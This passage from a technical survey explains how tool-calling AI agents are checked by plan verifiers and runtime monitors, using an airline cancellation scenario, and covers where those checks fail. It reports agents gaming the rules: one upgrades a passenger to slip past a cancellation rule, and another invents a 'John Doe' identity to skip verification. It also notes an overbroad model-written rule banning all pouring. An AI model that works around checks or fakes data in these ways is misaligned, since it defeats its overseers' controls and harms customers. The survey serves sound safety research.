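On the path to NOT_PERMITTED, the cancellation log is empty, so N2 holds. On the path to DONE, the plan looks up the reservation at step 0, computes the hours at step 1 and cancels at step 2. The cancellation log then has one entry and the status log has none, so Dafny cannot prove the condition and Soteria rejects the plan.

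### The diagnostic and the repaired plan

The planner then receives a diagnostic that identifies the failed specification, along with advice for that kind of mistake. In the repaired plan, a new state, CHECK_FLOWN, comes between LOOKUP and CHECK_AGE and calls the status tool. Because the tool may return "false", the plan also needs a guard that lets it continue to a cancellation only if the result is "true". The status check is now at step 1 and the cancellation at step 3, and with the guard, N2 holds on every path. In the run that He and colleagues show, the status comes back clear, the customer had booked 12 hours earlier, and the agent cancels.

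Other verifiers return different information. Lee and colleagues' tool lists the broken rules, and ten of the twelve participants also wanted it to suggest fixes. Nikolaou and colleagues give the model a counterexample, a plain-language description of a path through the plan that ends in a violation. This shows where the plan goes wrong, but they have not measured how often it leads to a good repair. They switched repair off in their main comparison, except for plans that used unsupported Python.

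A plan that passes verification can still be unhelpful. The airline's policy in He and colleagues' tests also allows a customer to cancel if the airline has cancelled the flight, but the fuller plan has no branch for this. The plan still passes, because refusing a cancellation breaks no specification. A plan that refused every customer would also pass. Nikolaou and colleagues address part of this problem by writing specifications in computation tree logic (CTL), which can distinguish "on every path" from "on some path". The designer can require that, when a customer wants to cancel and the rules allow it, some path reaches a cancellation. This would reject the plan that always refuses, but not the plan with one missing branch.

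### N3 on every path to an end state

N3 has the same form as a rule that He and colleagues use for file handling, under which an agent must read a file back after writing it. For N3, every entry in the cancellation log needs a later entry for the same reservation in the confirmation log. The repaired plan has three kinds of path:

| Path | Cancellation | N2 | N3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passenger has flown a leg, so the plan refuses | None | Holds | Holds |
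| No flights flown, but booked more than 24 hours ago, so the plan refuses | None | Holds | Holds |
| No flights flown and booked within 24 hours | One | Holds | Fails: no confirmation |

The verifier rejects the plan because of the third path, and the planner can fix the plan by adding a confirmation between DO_CANCEL and DONE. The verifier also checks N3 at halting states, so it would reject a plan that halts after a cancellation without a confirmation.

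As with a shield, the result depends on whether the mail tool's contract allows it to fail. If it does, and N3 requires the message to succeed, no plan containing a cancellation can pass, because a plan has finitely many steps and every attempt to send the message might fail. The airline could change N3 to accept a handover to a person when the message fails.

A branching plan can also satisfy norms that depend on values not yet known. For N1, the plan can pass the reservation's payment method to the refund tool, and the verifier can prove that the refund uses that method without knowing which card it is. The verifier has to compare both the values and the reservation numbers, because Soteria's record of where data came from does not distinguish two calls to the same tool. If the plan looks up reservations A and B, that record alone doesn't show whether the card for A's refund came from B.

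For N4, the plan can look up the day's total and pay only if the total plus the new payment is at most $200. The lookup is needed because the logs start empty and omit earlier payments. The proof also assumes that no other session pays the same customer between the lookup and the payment.

### Loops and missing conditions

Soteria rejects any plan that can return to an earlier state, so a plan cannot keep checking a flight until its status changes. The plan language does have a command that repeats an action for each item in a list.

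Nikolaou and colleagues accept loops but simplify them. In their model of a Python plan, a loop may stop or continue after each round and an "if" may take either branch, whatever the actual condition. The model therefore contains every order of tool calls that the plan can produce and some that it cannot. This prevents the checker from missing a forbidden order, but it can cause false alarms. For example, if a plan cancels several reservations in one loop and sends the confirmations in a second, the model includes a run in which the second loop stops before sending anything, so the checker reports a violation of N3. Moving each confirmation into the first loop, directly after its cancellation, would remove the alarm.

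Leaving out the conditions also limits what the checker can prove about N2. A plan that cancels if the status is clear produces the same model as a plan that cancels if it is not, because both become a status check followed by a possible cancellation. So the checker, like a token mask, can certify only the order of the two calls.

One of Nikolaou and colleagues' formulas also leaves out the identifier that would link two calls. It is meant to make an agent resolve or escalate every incident ticket it creates, but a plan that creates two tickets and resolves only one passes.

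Even so, such a check can find many faults. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security agent and an unsafe plan for each, and their checker caught all seven plans. A simplified version of CaMeL, an existing defence that checks individual calls, caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not designed to express, so the result reflects which rules each method can express, not how often real plans fail. The plan check fully covered 22 of an existing set of 28 CaMeL policies. Most of the other six depend on facts available only at runtime, such as who can read a shared file.

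### Checking the formula as well as the plan

A verifier can approve a bad plan if the formula is wrong. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a standard planning language, had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues had people review every generated formula and tool contract, which took a few hours for each of three domains. When they later audited their results, they still found wrong and missing specifications.

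Templates can prevent some of these errors. When Nikolaou and colleagues asked models to write CTL directly, the share of usable formulas ranged from 28% for GPT-4.1 nano to 99.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Haiku instead chose from a list of requirement types and a fixed program wrote the formulas, all 182 were usable. A usable formula may still express the wrong requirement. The actions Haiku extracted as required exactly matched the reference solution on 85 of 97 tasks.

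Zuzuárregui and Carpin add a test of whether the formula matches the user's request. One language model writes the robot's plan from a farmer's request, and another writes a temporal formula from the same request without seeing the plan. The program Spot generates sample runs that satisfy the formula. A third model, the arbiter, compares these runs with the request, and if they don't match, the second model rewrites the formula. Once the arbiter approves, the model checker SPIN checks the plan against the formula. If it finds a violation, the first model rewrites the plan. The whole process allows ten retries.

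The sample runs can reveal a misunderstanding that is hard to spot in a formula. One request asked for two CO2 readings of two neighbouring trees, which could mean two readings of each tree or one of each. The arbiter rejected the runs from the first formula, and the second model corrected that formula.

Across 14 requests with five attempts each, the system produced a verified plan that matched the user's intention in 63 of 70 attempts. The arbiter or SPIN raised 16 conflicts, and the system recovered from 10 of them. Two loosely worded requests each succeeded in only two of five attempts. When the plan and formula disagree, the system cannot tell for certain which is wrong, so it first treats the formula as wrong, then the plan once the arbiter has approved the formula. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4, writes both the plan and the formula, so both may contain the same misreading. The arbiter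 is GPT-5, a model from another company, to reduce this risk.

Checking a plan against a formula taken from the request won't reveal that the request is unsafe. One farmer asked the robot to plant 300 feet of seed in a row, in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. A plan that did this would match the request and take the robot out of the field. The field's limits need a separate specification that applies to every mission, and the checker needs a model of distances to test it.

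### Longer plans and sub-plans

To check a plan, SPIN builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula, then explores it together with the plan's model. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that SPIN reports a counterexample if some run belongs to both, and that otherwise the formula holds for every run of the model. The number of combined states can reach the number of states in the model times the number in the automaton.

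The model's states also have to include any data that later steps depend on. Ten yes-or-no results can produce 1,024 (2^10) combinations, and each further result doubles the number. Soteria doesn't list the combinations, but its formulas grow with the number of cases, and Dafny may run out of time. Long plans are also difficult for the language model. Zuzuárregui and Carpin found more syntax errors as missions grew, and had trouble with plans of more than 20 tasks unless they split the plans up.

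Soteria splits plans into sub-plans, each of which handles one standard procedure, such as a cancellation or a refund. After He and colleagues verify a sub-plan once, a larger plan can call it like a tool. The verifier checks that the sub-plan's requirements hold at that point and assumes that the sub-plan will do what its contract specifies, without re-examining its internal steps. The larger plan also specifies what to do if the sub-plan halts, such as handing the case to a person.

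He et al. tested the effect with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks from τ²-bench. The agent wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation and had eight retries each time.

| | Single plan | With sub-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of states | 11 | 8 |
| Verified on the first attempt | 23.3% | 48.5% |
| Verified within the retry budget | 38 of 60 turns | 65 of 68 turns |

The remaining failures were also easier to fix with sub-plans, since most were mistakes in the plan's syntax. Without sub-plans, the planner often kept violating specifications across retries because fixing a violation required a new design. The experiment covers one model in one domain, and part of the gain comes from the work He and colleagues did to prepare the sub-plans before the conversation.

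Sub-plans work best for norms that apply within one procedure. If the cancellation sub-plan has to satisfy N3 by itself, it must also send the confirmation. N4 is harder because a refund sub-plan and a voucher sub-plan could each stay below $200 but together exceed it. Their contracts have to include the amounts they pay so that the parent plan can check the total.

### When the certificate applies

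Because the proof relies on the tool contracts, Soteria checks each tool result against its contract during the run and stops if the result breaks it. This catches a cancellation tool that returns an uncancelled reservation, but not a status tool that wrongly reports that no flights have been flown, unless the contract gives the runtime some way to recognise the error.

Plans can also leave a decision to a language model, such as which flights to offer. The planner specifies a condition that the answer must meet, such as every flight having enough seats for the party. The verifier assumes the condition holds. The runtime tests the model's answer against it, queries the model again if the answer fails, and halts after a fixed number of failed attempts. The proof covers only the stated condition, so the chosen flights may have enough seats but depart on the wrong day.

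Soteria normally shows the plan to the agent as guidance and lets it choose other calls, so a separate monitor checks each call before it runs. The monitor is also needed when the retries run out before any plan passes. In that case, Soteria uses the plan that passed the most checks and warns the agent about the specifications Soteria could not verify.

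## Blocking or correcting actions as the agent takes them

A runtime monitor can protect an agent that has a verified plan, a partly verified plan or no plan at all. It needs no access to the model, only a place between the model's output and the tools. For every call that the agent proposes, the monitor does the following:

1. It intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. It adds the call to the trace as a tentative entry, with arguments but no result.
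3. It evaluates the specifications that this call could violate.
4. It allows the call, blocks it with a reason, substitutes another call or escalates the case to a person.
5. If the call ran, it records the result. Otherwise it removes the tentative entry.

### One session, call by call

Suppose a customer wants to cancel reservation A and asks for $100 because an earlier flight was late. The airline has paid this customer $150 in compensation today. The monitor can judge N2 from the session's trace. To judge N4, it also needs the day's running total, which it keeps in a database that all sessions share.

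| Proposed call | Evaluation with the tentative entry | Decision | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel A | N2: no clear status check on A | Block: "Check the status of A first" | Unchanged |
| Check status of A | No norm restricts this call | Allow | No flights flown |
| Cancel A | N2: clear check on record | Allow | A cancelled, confirmation owed |
| Pay $100 | N4: 150 + 100 = 250, over the cap | Block: "$50 left today" | Total still $150 |
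| Pay $50 | N4: 150 + 50 = 200, within the cap | Allow | Total $200 |
| Send confirmation for A | No norm restricts this call | Allow | Nothing owed |

The monitor could instead have replaced the $100 payment with one of $50. The result it returns would then have to show the new amount, or the agent would promise the customer $100. The monitor could also have escalated the request to a supervisor, but N4 makes no exception for supervisors, so the airline would first have to add one to the formula.

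If the monitor updates the total only after a payment succeeds, two sessions with the same customer could both read $150, each pay $50, and together exceed the cap. The monitor can prevent this by reserving the amount when it allows the call and releasing it if the payment fails. If the payment tool times out without reporting whether the money left the account, keeping the reservation may block a legitimate payment later, but it cannot push spending over the cap.

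### Rules with a trigger, a check and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which designers state when a monitor should intervene and how. In this language, N2 could read:

```
rule @status_before_cancel
trigger cancel_reservation
check !status_cleared
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. It can be a proposed action, a change in the environment or the agent's attempt to finish. The check is a list of predicates, and the rule applies only if all of them are true. Here the exclamation mark means "not", so the rule applies if the reservation has no clear status check. The "enforce" line sets the response, and AgentSpec offers four:

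- `stop` ends the task.
- `user_inspection` lets the user approve the action or end the task.
- `invoke_action` runs an action that the designer chose in advance.
- `llm_self_examine` informs the model of the violation and has it plan a corrective action.

AgentSpec has no temporal operators such as "until", so the designer has to write the temporal part of N2 as Python code inside `status_cleared`, which searches the trace for a check on the right reservation. This is flexible, but a solver or model checker can't analyse the rule as it could a formula.

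The third response is useful for N3. When the agent tries to finish, a rule could make the monitor check whether a confirmation is outstanding and, if so, send a template message itself. This would work only if the session ends normally, not if it crashes.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three domains. For code, they gave an agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these. In two categories the rules flagged none of the 58 programs, because the agent had not written the flaw it was asked for. The rules flagged 91% of the programs in the other categories. On review, Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one alert in six would have interrupted a user unnecessarily.

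For a household robot, the rules prevented every dangerous action in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without them, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With the rules, the robot completed fewer safe tasks, 54.26% instead of 58.62%. In eight self-driving scenarios, the car obeyed the traffic laws in every run with the rules. But the designers had written the rules from descriptions of the same dangers, so these results show how well a monitor handles risks that someone has foreseen.

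Evaluating the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents' tasks took 10 to 25 seconds. Writing the rules takes more effort. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write them, the rules caught 87% of the risky code, but one of the rules it wrote for the robot banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

### Checking formulas directly on the trace

The monitor in Soteria, built by He and colleagues, evaluates formulas instead of hand-written code. When it starts, it builds an index that links each tool to the specifications mentioning it and records whether each specification restricts calls to the tool or requires one later. Under the airline's norms, the monitor evaluates N2 when the agent proposes a cancellation and doesn't need to evaluate anything for a status check. The index matters more as policies grow, and He and colleagues wrote 24 specifications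 for the airline domain alone.

The monitor needs no solver. To evaluate N2, it searches for an earlier status check with the same reservation number and the result "true" for each cancellation in the extended trace. Agent-C's solver also looks for a compliant continuation, which Soteria's monitor doesn't do. The monitor would therefore allow a cancellation for a customer whom another rule forbids the agent to message, after which the agent could no longer satisfy N3.

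Direct evaluation adds almost no overhead. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, the median step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it, because early blocks kept the agent from taking long detours.

Some specifications depend on a call's result, so the monitor evaluates them again after the tool returns, when the action has already taken effect. The problem is worse for N3, which the monitor evaluates only when the task ends. If the agent cancelled A and finished without writing to the customer, the final check reports the breach but can't prevent it. The airline's staff can still use the report to send the message late.

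A program is also better suited to checking actions than a language model. In *VerAct* (Nguyen, 2026), a model proposes actions and a symbolic program verifies them. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, this design completed 80.1% of tasks and violated no constraints. Performance was 41% worse when the models verified their own actions. Confusion about time caused 62.9% of the errors, and arithmetic caused 33.5%. A model could make these mistakes when checking N2, which depends on the order of events, and N4, which depends on a sum.

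### Earlier monitors for games and robots

Researchers had put monitors between learned policies and their actions before tool-calling agents became common. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) adds one to a program that had learned to play Pac-Man. The "vegan" version of the game forbids eating ghosts. The supervisor records events and checks the program's possible actions against the norms as the game runs. To do this, it translates the current state and the norms into defeasible deontic logic and passes them to a theorem prover.

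Deontic logic explicitly represents obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that one rule can override another. An airline using such a logic could add a supervisor's waiver as a permission that overrides N1, without rewriting N1.

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) later used the supervisor during training. The prover's conclusions determine when the program is punished, and the program learns to balance avoiding violations against pursuing its other goal. This can make violations less common, but training alone doesn't block a violation that the program still chooses.

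Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built a monitor for robots controlled by a language model. GPT-4 translates constraints from English into linear temporal logic, experts verify the formulas, and software converts them into an automaton. The monitor allows an action if the automaton can still reach an accepting state afterwards. It allows the robot to finish only if the automaton is in an accepting state.

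In one example, a robot put a book on a shelf and tried to end its task. The constraints required it to visit the television and deliver some mail after shelving the book, so the monitor blocked it from finishing. The robot did both and tried again. The monitor blocked it a second time because it had been in the hallway, which meant it also had to visit a statue. For the airline, the same check would keep a session open until the agent had sent the confirmation. As with any check on closing, the agent could still do nothing.

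Yang and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulated home with one to five constraints per task:

| Agent | Navigation: completed | Navigation: kept constraints | Handling objects: completed | Handling objects: kept constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-checked constraints in the prompt | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Monitor, formulas not verified by experts | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Monitor, formulas verified by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

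Wrong formulas lowered both completion and safety. The tasks were easy, because each prompt contained an example with the correct sequence of actions, and the simulator gave the monitor exact information about every object. In a second test, on a physical robot, the agent with constraints only in its prompt followed them all in 75% of runs with fewer than five constraints, and in no runs with more than five. With the monitor, the robot followed all its constraints throughout.

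### Warning before a violation

As with the robot that had to reach its charger, the last moment before a violation may be too late to act. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the risk in advance from records of how the agent usually behaves. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method works as follows:

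1. The designer chooses a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each possible combination is a state.
2. Software counts how often each state follows each other state in recorded runs. In their example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and it turned the stove on next in 31 of them, or 16.85%.
3. These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The software adds one to the count of every possible transition, so the chain doesn't treat an unseen transition as impossible.
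4. A model checker computes, for each state, the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe one.
5. During a task, the monitor looks up this probability and intervenes if it is below a threshold.

For up to 32 states, the lookup takes less than 50 milliseconds.

The same method could help with N3. After a cancellation, the monitor could estimate how likely the agent is to send the confirmation before closing the session, and remind the agent if the probability is low.

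Wang, Wei and colleagues measured how early the warnings came in seven driving scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, with three scenarios under one second. At 0.7, the longest average warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. An operator could not use that setting for emergency stops, though it might be acceptable for warnings that do little harm when they are wrong.

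The estimates also rest on little data. Wang, Wei and colleagues recorded 30 runs per scenario. To be 95% confident that an estimate was within 0.1 of the true probability, they would have needed at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks. Even then, the guarantee would depend on the states containing everything relevant. A state that recorded only "status check done" would predict N2 badly, because it would omit which reservation the agent had checked. The chain also describes how the agent behaved before deployment, and an agent may behave differently after a warning.

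### When a block leaves no way forward

The main objection to monitors is that blocking a wrong action doesn't give the agent the right one. A monitor may also intervene after the agent has done part of the task. Suppose the agent cancels reservation A to rebook the customer, then tries to charge the new booking to a card that isn't in the customer's profile. The airline policy in τ²-bench forbids this, so the monitor blocks the payment, and the customer is left without a reservation.

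Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured how agents cope with blocked actions on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They ran 50 airline and 115 retail tasks three times each with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. One version of the agent called tools directly. The other two added a planning step and a verifier, which in one version also had the domain's policy. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. After a rejection the agent could revise its action, but if the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the third ran anyway.

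| Model and domain | No verifier: completed | No verifier: safe success | Verifier with policy: completed | Verifier with policy: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In retail, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant proposals, but safe success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and agent version, and reached 5.3% in the other. Task completion after an intervention was highest for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, at 21%, and was close to zero in the hardest retail cases.

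Blocking explains only a small part of these poor numbers. Safe success was at least as low without a verifier. The completion rate was 21.3% in runs with no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% in runs with rejections alone, and 7.7% in runs with both. The retail figure of zero for GPT-OSS-20B is based on only three rejections on safety grounds.

Sah and colleagues traced most of the unsafe behaviour to invented identifiers, which appeared in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details and asked for another way to verify their identity. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 instead. The tool accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

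The verifier had trouble catching such inventions because it read the conversation as text and did not track where each value came from. It also sometimes rejected the tools that customers need to identify themselves. The 94.1% figure is hard to reconcile with so many unsafe completions. The rule that let a third proposal run anyway applied in only 28 runs, so the verifier probably missed most of the violations.

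The second cause was stalling. After about 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and repeated itself or ran out of turns. More attempts would probably not have helped. In the 28 runs with three rejections in a row, the verifier gave the same reason each time, and the agent completed the task in only one of them. In a separate retail test, raising the turn limit from 30 to 80 did not improve results.

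The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. The versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, partly because they also had a planning step. A monitor that evaluates formulas doesn't need the verifier's model calls, but the agent still has to revise blocked actions. Sah and colleagues leave open whether much larger models would have the same trouble recovering.

To catch invented identifiers, they propose a program that rejects any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. This is a norm over the trace, and a monitor like Soteria's can evaluate it. It would not have stopped the lookup of John Doe, because his name and postcode should have come from the customer. To stop that lookup, the monitor would need a trace that also includes the customer's messages.

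### Helping the agent recover

How well an agent recovers from a block depends partly on the feedback it gets. Yang and colleagues point out that a bare refusal leaves the model's probabilities almost unchanged, so the model is likely to propose something similar again. Their monitor therefore has a language model explain which constraint the action violated, and adds the explanation to the prompt. The automaton still decides whether the action is allowed, so a bad explanation can't let a violation through, although it can confuse the robot. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) applies the idea to whole plans, using a logic-based checker to give the model the reason a plan was unsafe so that the model can repair it.

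Wang, Wei and colleagues compared two ways for a monitor to intervene with a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. At the same threshold, the monitor either ended the task or added a warning to the prompt, giving the rule, the current state and the predicted risk.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
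| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Warn and continue | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The warning preserved far more of the agent's usefulness than stopping at the same threshold, and it did better on both measures than stopping at 0.5. But it left more than five times as many unsafe outcomes as stopping at 0.9, because the agent could ignore it. A designer can combine the two by warning early and blocking only the call that would break the norm.

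When an action is rejected, a good explanation identifies the missing step. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, the agent tried to change a booking without verifying the customer's identity. The rejection listed the accepted forms of identification, so the agent asked the customer for them and then completed the task safely. For N4, the explanation would state how much the agent may still pay.

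The monitor's reasons for blocking an action can also reveal loopholes. If the monitor reports that only business-class passengers may cancel after 24 hours, the agent might upgrade the passenger first, as GPT-5.4-mini did on τ²-bench without that hint. The airline then needs a separate norm against upgrading a reservation to cancel it.

Soteria gives the agent a plan in the form of a flowchart of the remaining steps, and removes branches as results rule them out. After a block, the agent can look for another branch, and it falls back on its own reasoning only if there is none. He and colleagues tested adding the monitor to an agent that already had such plans. On 50 airline tasks, completion rose from 54% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62% with Gemini 3 Flash. The rise was three tasks, so it may be chance, but blocking did not reduce completion for either model. The test did not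 include the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much the plan helped the agent recover from blocks.

Soteria also has a strict mode that blocks every call outside the plan, which suits high-stakes work but can hinder customers. If a customer asks about a second reservation during a cancellation, strict mode blocks the lookup even though it breaks no norm.

Some blocks should be final. Once a status check has shown that one leg has been flown, the message "Check the status first" would make the agent keep repeating the check. The monitor has the result on record, so it can instead report that the reservation is no longer eligible.

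## Responding when the world differs from the plan

An agent carries out its plan over the seconds or minutes after writing it. In that time, the facts, the customer's request and even the norms can change. The table lists five such changes in a session where the agent is supposed to cancel reservation A.

| Change | Check on the plan | Check on each call | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
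| The status tool returns "flight diverted", which nobody expected | Helps if the plan has a branch for "any other result" | Finds no clear result on record when the agent tries to cancel | Block the cancellation, then replan or hand over to a person |
| The cancellation call fails | Helps if the tool's contract allows for failure | Receives the error when the call returns | Retry, if the first attempt had no effect |
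| Someone else changes the reservation after the status check | No help | Detects the change only by reading the database again | Block the cancellation, or repair the damage afterwards |
| The customer no longer wants to cancel | No help | Detects nothing, because cancelling still satisfies N1 to N4 | Write a new plan |
| The airline changes a norm, or the customer withdraws consent | No help | Applies the new rule once the checker has it | Block later calls, but not undo earlier ones |

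A token mask on a plan and a plan verifier share a column because both finish before the change happens. Agent-C's check during generation and a runtime monitor share another because both evaluate each call using the real results so far. The monitor can also run an action itself.

### Strict and guided execution

How freely the agent can react depends on how the runtime uses a verified plan. In the strict mode of He and colleagues' Soteria, the runtime permits only calls that match a step available at the plan's current state. When it blocks a call, it gives the model a list of the available ones. Only fully verified plans may run in this mode, and they run without the separate monitor. In guided mode, the agent may make any call that the monitor allows.

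This is why guided mode allows the unplanned lookup of a second reservation that strict mode blocks.

The same difference affects the diverted flight. If the status tool's contract allows the value "diverted", a verified plan has a branch for it, but that branch may simply halt. In guided mode, the agent can investigate further while the monitor keeps blocking the cancellation. However, once the agent leaves the plan, the verifier's proof that a confirmation would follow no longer applies.

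### Failed calls and broken contracts

When an approved call fails, for instance because of a network timeout, Soteria discards the pending call, passes the error to the model and stays in the same state so that the model can retry. Retrying a lookup is harmless, but retrying a payment would pay the customer twice if the first request had reached the airline before the connection failed.

A lost reply can also leave the trace incomplete. If the monitor records only calls that returned a result, it will miss a cancellation that went through without a reply, and with it the fact that the agent owes a confirmation. The runtime should look up the reservation before it retries. The airline can also give each request a unique number, so that the tool can detect a repeat and return the earlier result instead of acting again.

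When a result breaks the tool's contract, Soteria stops the run, which can leave obligations unmet. For example, if an airline introduces the status "cancellation pending" without updating the contract, Soteria halts after submitting the cancellation, and the customer gets no confirmation. Whoever takes over the case needs a list of the obligations the agent hasn't met.

### The gap between check and action

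Security researchers call the interval between reading a fact and acting on it the gap between time of check and time of use. For N2, the sequence might be:

1. At 10:00:00, the status tool reports that the passenger has flown no flights.
2. At 10:00:08, the agent proposes the cancellation, and the monitor allows it.
3. At 10:00:09, the database cancels the reservation.

If at 10:00:05 another system records the outbound leg as flown, a monitor that relies on the trace still allows the cancellation. A monitor that queries the database at step 2 blocks it. Neither monitor can catch a record that arrives between steps 2 and 3.

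In Agent-C, the solver runs after the database query, so the queried value could be two minutes old by the time the call runs. This matters if another process changes the data, which Kamath and colleagues assume does not happen.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks contained a step that relied on an earlier reading that could since have changed. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o:

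- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
- An automatic detector, which relied on the tools' descriptions, found 14% of the vulnerable plans.
- Fusing two tools into one, so that the second runs without waiting for the model, cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. By the manual count, 55 of the 66 original plans were vulnerable, so the 12% probably includes only the vulnerabilities the detector could find.

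Browser agents have a longer gap because they have to interpret a page before each click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on pages that changed while the model was deciding. In one case, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 before the click. All ten agents acted on the outdated value in every case of this kind. Agents that select page elements by identity instead of screen position resisted pop-ups and shifting layouts, but finding the correct button doesn't help when the price beside it has changed.

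Telling one of these agents to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues then added software that watches the page while the model decides and aborts the action if anything relevant has changed. This shortened the time in which a change could go unnoticed from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds, and added less than 0.05 seconds per action. It prevented every error in 14 cases with ten runs each. The test counted wrong actions and did not measure whether the agent completed its tasks. Harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can also stop the agent.

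The gap closes completely only if the check and the action are one atomic operation, so no other process can change the data in between. Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept an action together with a precondition and carry it out only if the precondition still holds. An airline can build this into its own cancellation tool. The tool would take the condition "no flights flown", and the database would test it and cancel in a single transaction. If the condition fails, the tool changes nothing and returns the current status. This works only if the same database holds both the booking and the record of flown flights. If a separate departure system reports flown flights several minutes late, the cancellation can still be wrong.

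A check can also go out of date long before the agent acts, for example while the customer is thinking, and N2 has no time window to cover this. Let changed(r) be true at a step where the trace records that someone else altered reservation r. The designer can then add:

G (changed(r) → ((¬cancel(r) U clear(r)) ∨ G ¬cancel(r)))

The part after the arrow is N2, so every recorded change makes the agent check again before cancelling. The rule has no effect on changes that never reach the monitor.

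### Showing the agent the current facts

Blocking an action based on outdated information leaves that information in the model's prompt. In *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), agents had to book clinic appointments on a portal that changed a session's location after the agent had read it. The page with the correct location remained available. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks without further information, in 2 when it was reminded to verify and given a link to that page, and in 15 when the confirmation step displayed the new location. A monitor that blocks a cancellation should therefore include the current status in its message instead of only telling the agent to check again.

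Software can also keep the prompt up to date. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) presents Concord, a system that links each tool result to its source. When the source changes, Concord can replace the old result, mark it as outdated, remove it, or require the agent to read the source again. In a test of 40 questions, a file changed right after the model had read it. Three models recovered in 37.5% to 60% of cases without help, in 57.5% to 77.5% when alerted to the change, and in all cases with Concord.

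That perfect score depends on detecting the change. In the test, Concord detected edits through a single file-editing tool. An airline's database has many other users, so it would have to send notifications of changes or the software would have to poll it.

### When the customer changes the request

If the customer decides to keep reservation A after all, cancelling it would still comply with all four norms. The designer can add a norm against cancelling after the customer has withdrawn the request, but a model then has to judge which messages count as a withdrawal.

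The agent also has to decide which earlier results it can still use. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives the example of a hotel search in which the agent has filtered by location and then by rating. If the user now wants to be near the airport, the results of the location filter are out of date. The results of the rating filter are out of date too, even though the user never mentioned ratings, because that filter was applied to the old list of hotels.

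On 1,080 revised travel tasks, GPT-4o achieved only 44% of the possible savings when it judged each result separately. When it instead classified the change once and ordinary software traced the consequences, it achieved 90% on a sample of paraphrased requests. When a fixed rule replaced the model, the method was always correct and cost 43% less than starting again.

These savings apply only to gathering information. Discarding a result doesn't undo a cancellation, and Chowdhury excludes side effects like this from the method. If the customer's change of mind arrives after the cancellation, the new plan has to include an attempt to restore the booking, and N3 still requires a confirmation from the agent.

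### When a norm changes

Withdrawn consent is easiest to handle if the designer has planned for it. "Send no messages after the customer withdraws consent" is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it as soon as the withdrawal is in the trace. But if the customer withdraws consent after the agent has cancelled A and before it has sent the confirmation, N3 requires a message that the other norm forbids. The agent can't satisfy both, whichever check is used, so the airline has to decide in advance which norm takes priority. It could, for example, accept a note in the customer's online account instead of a message.

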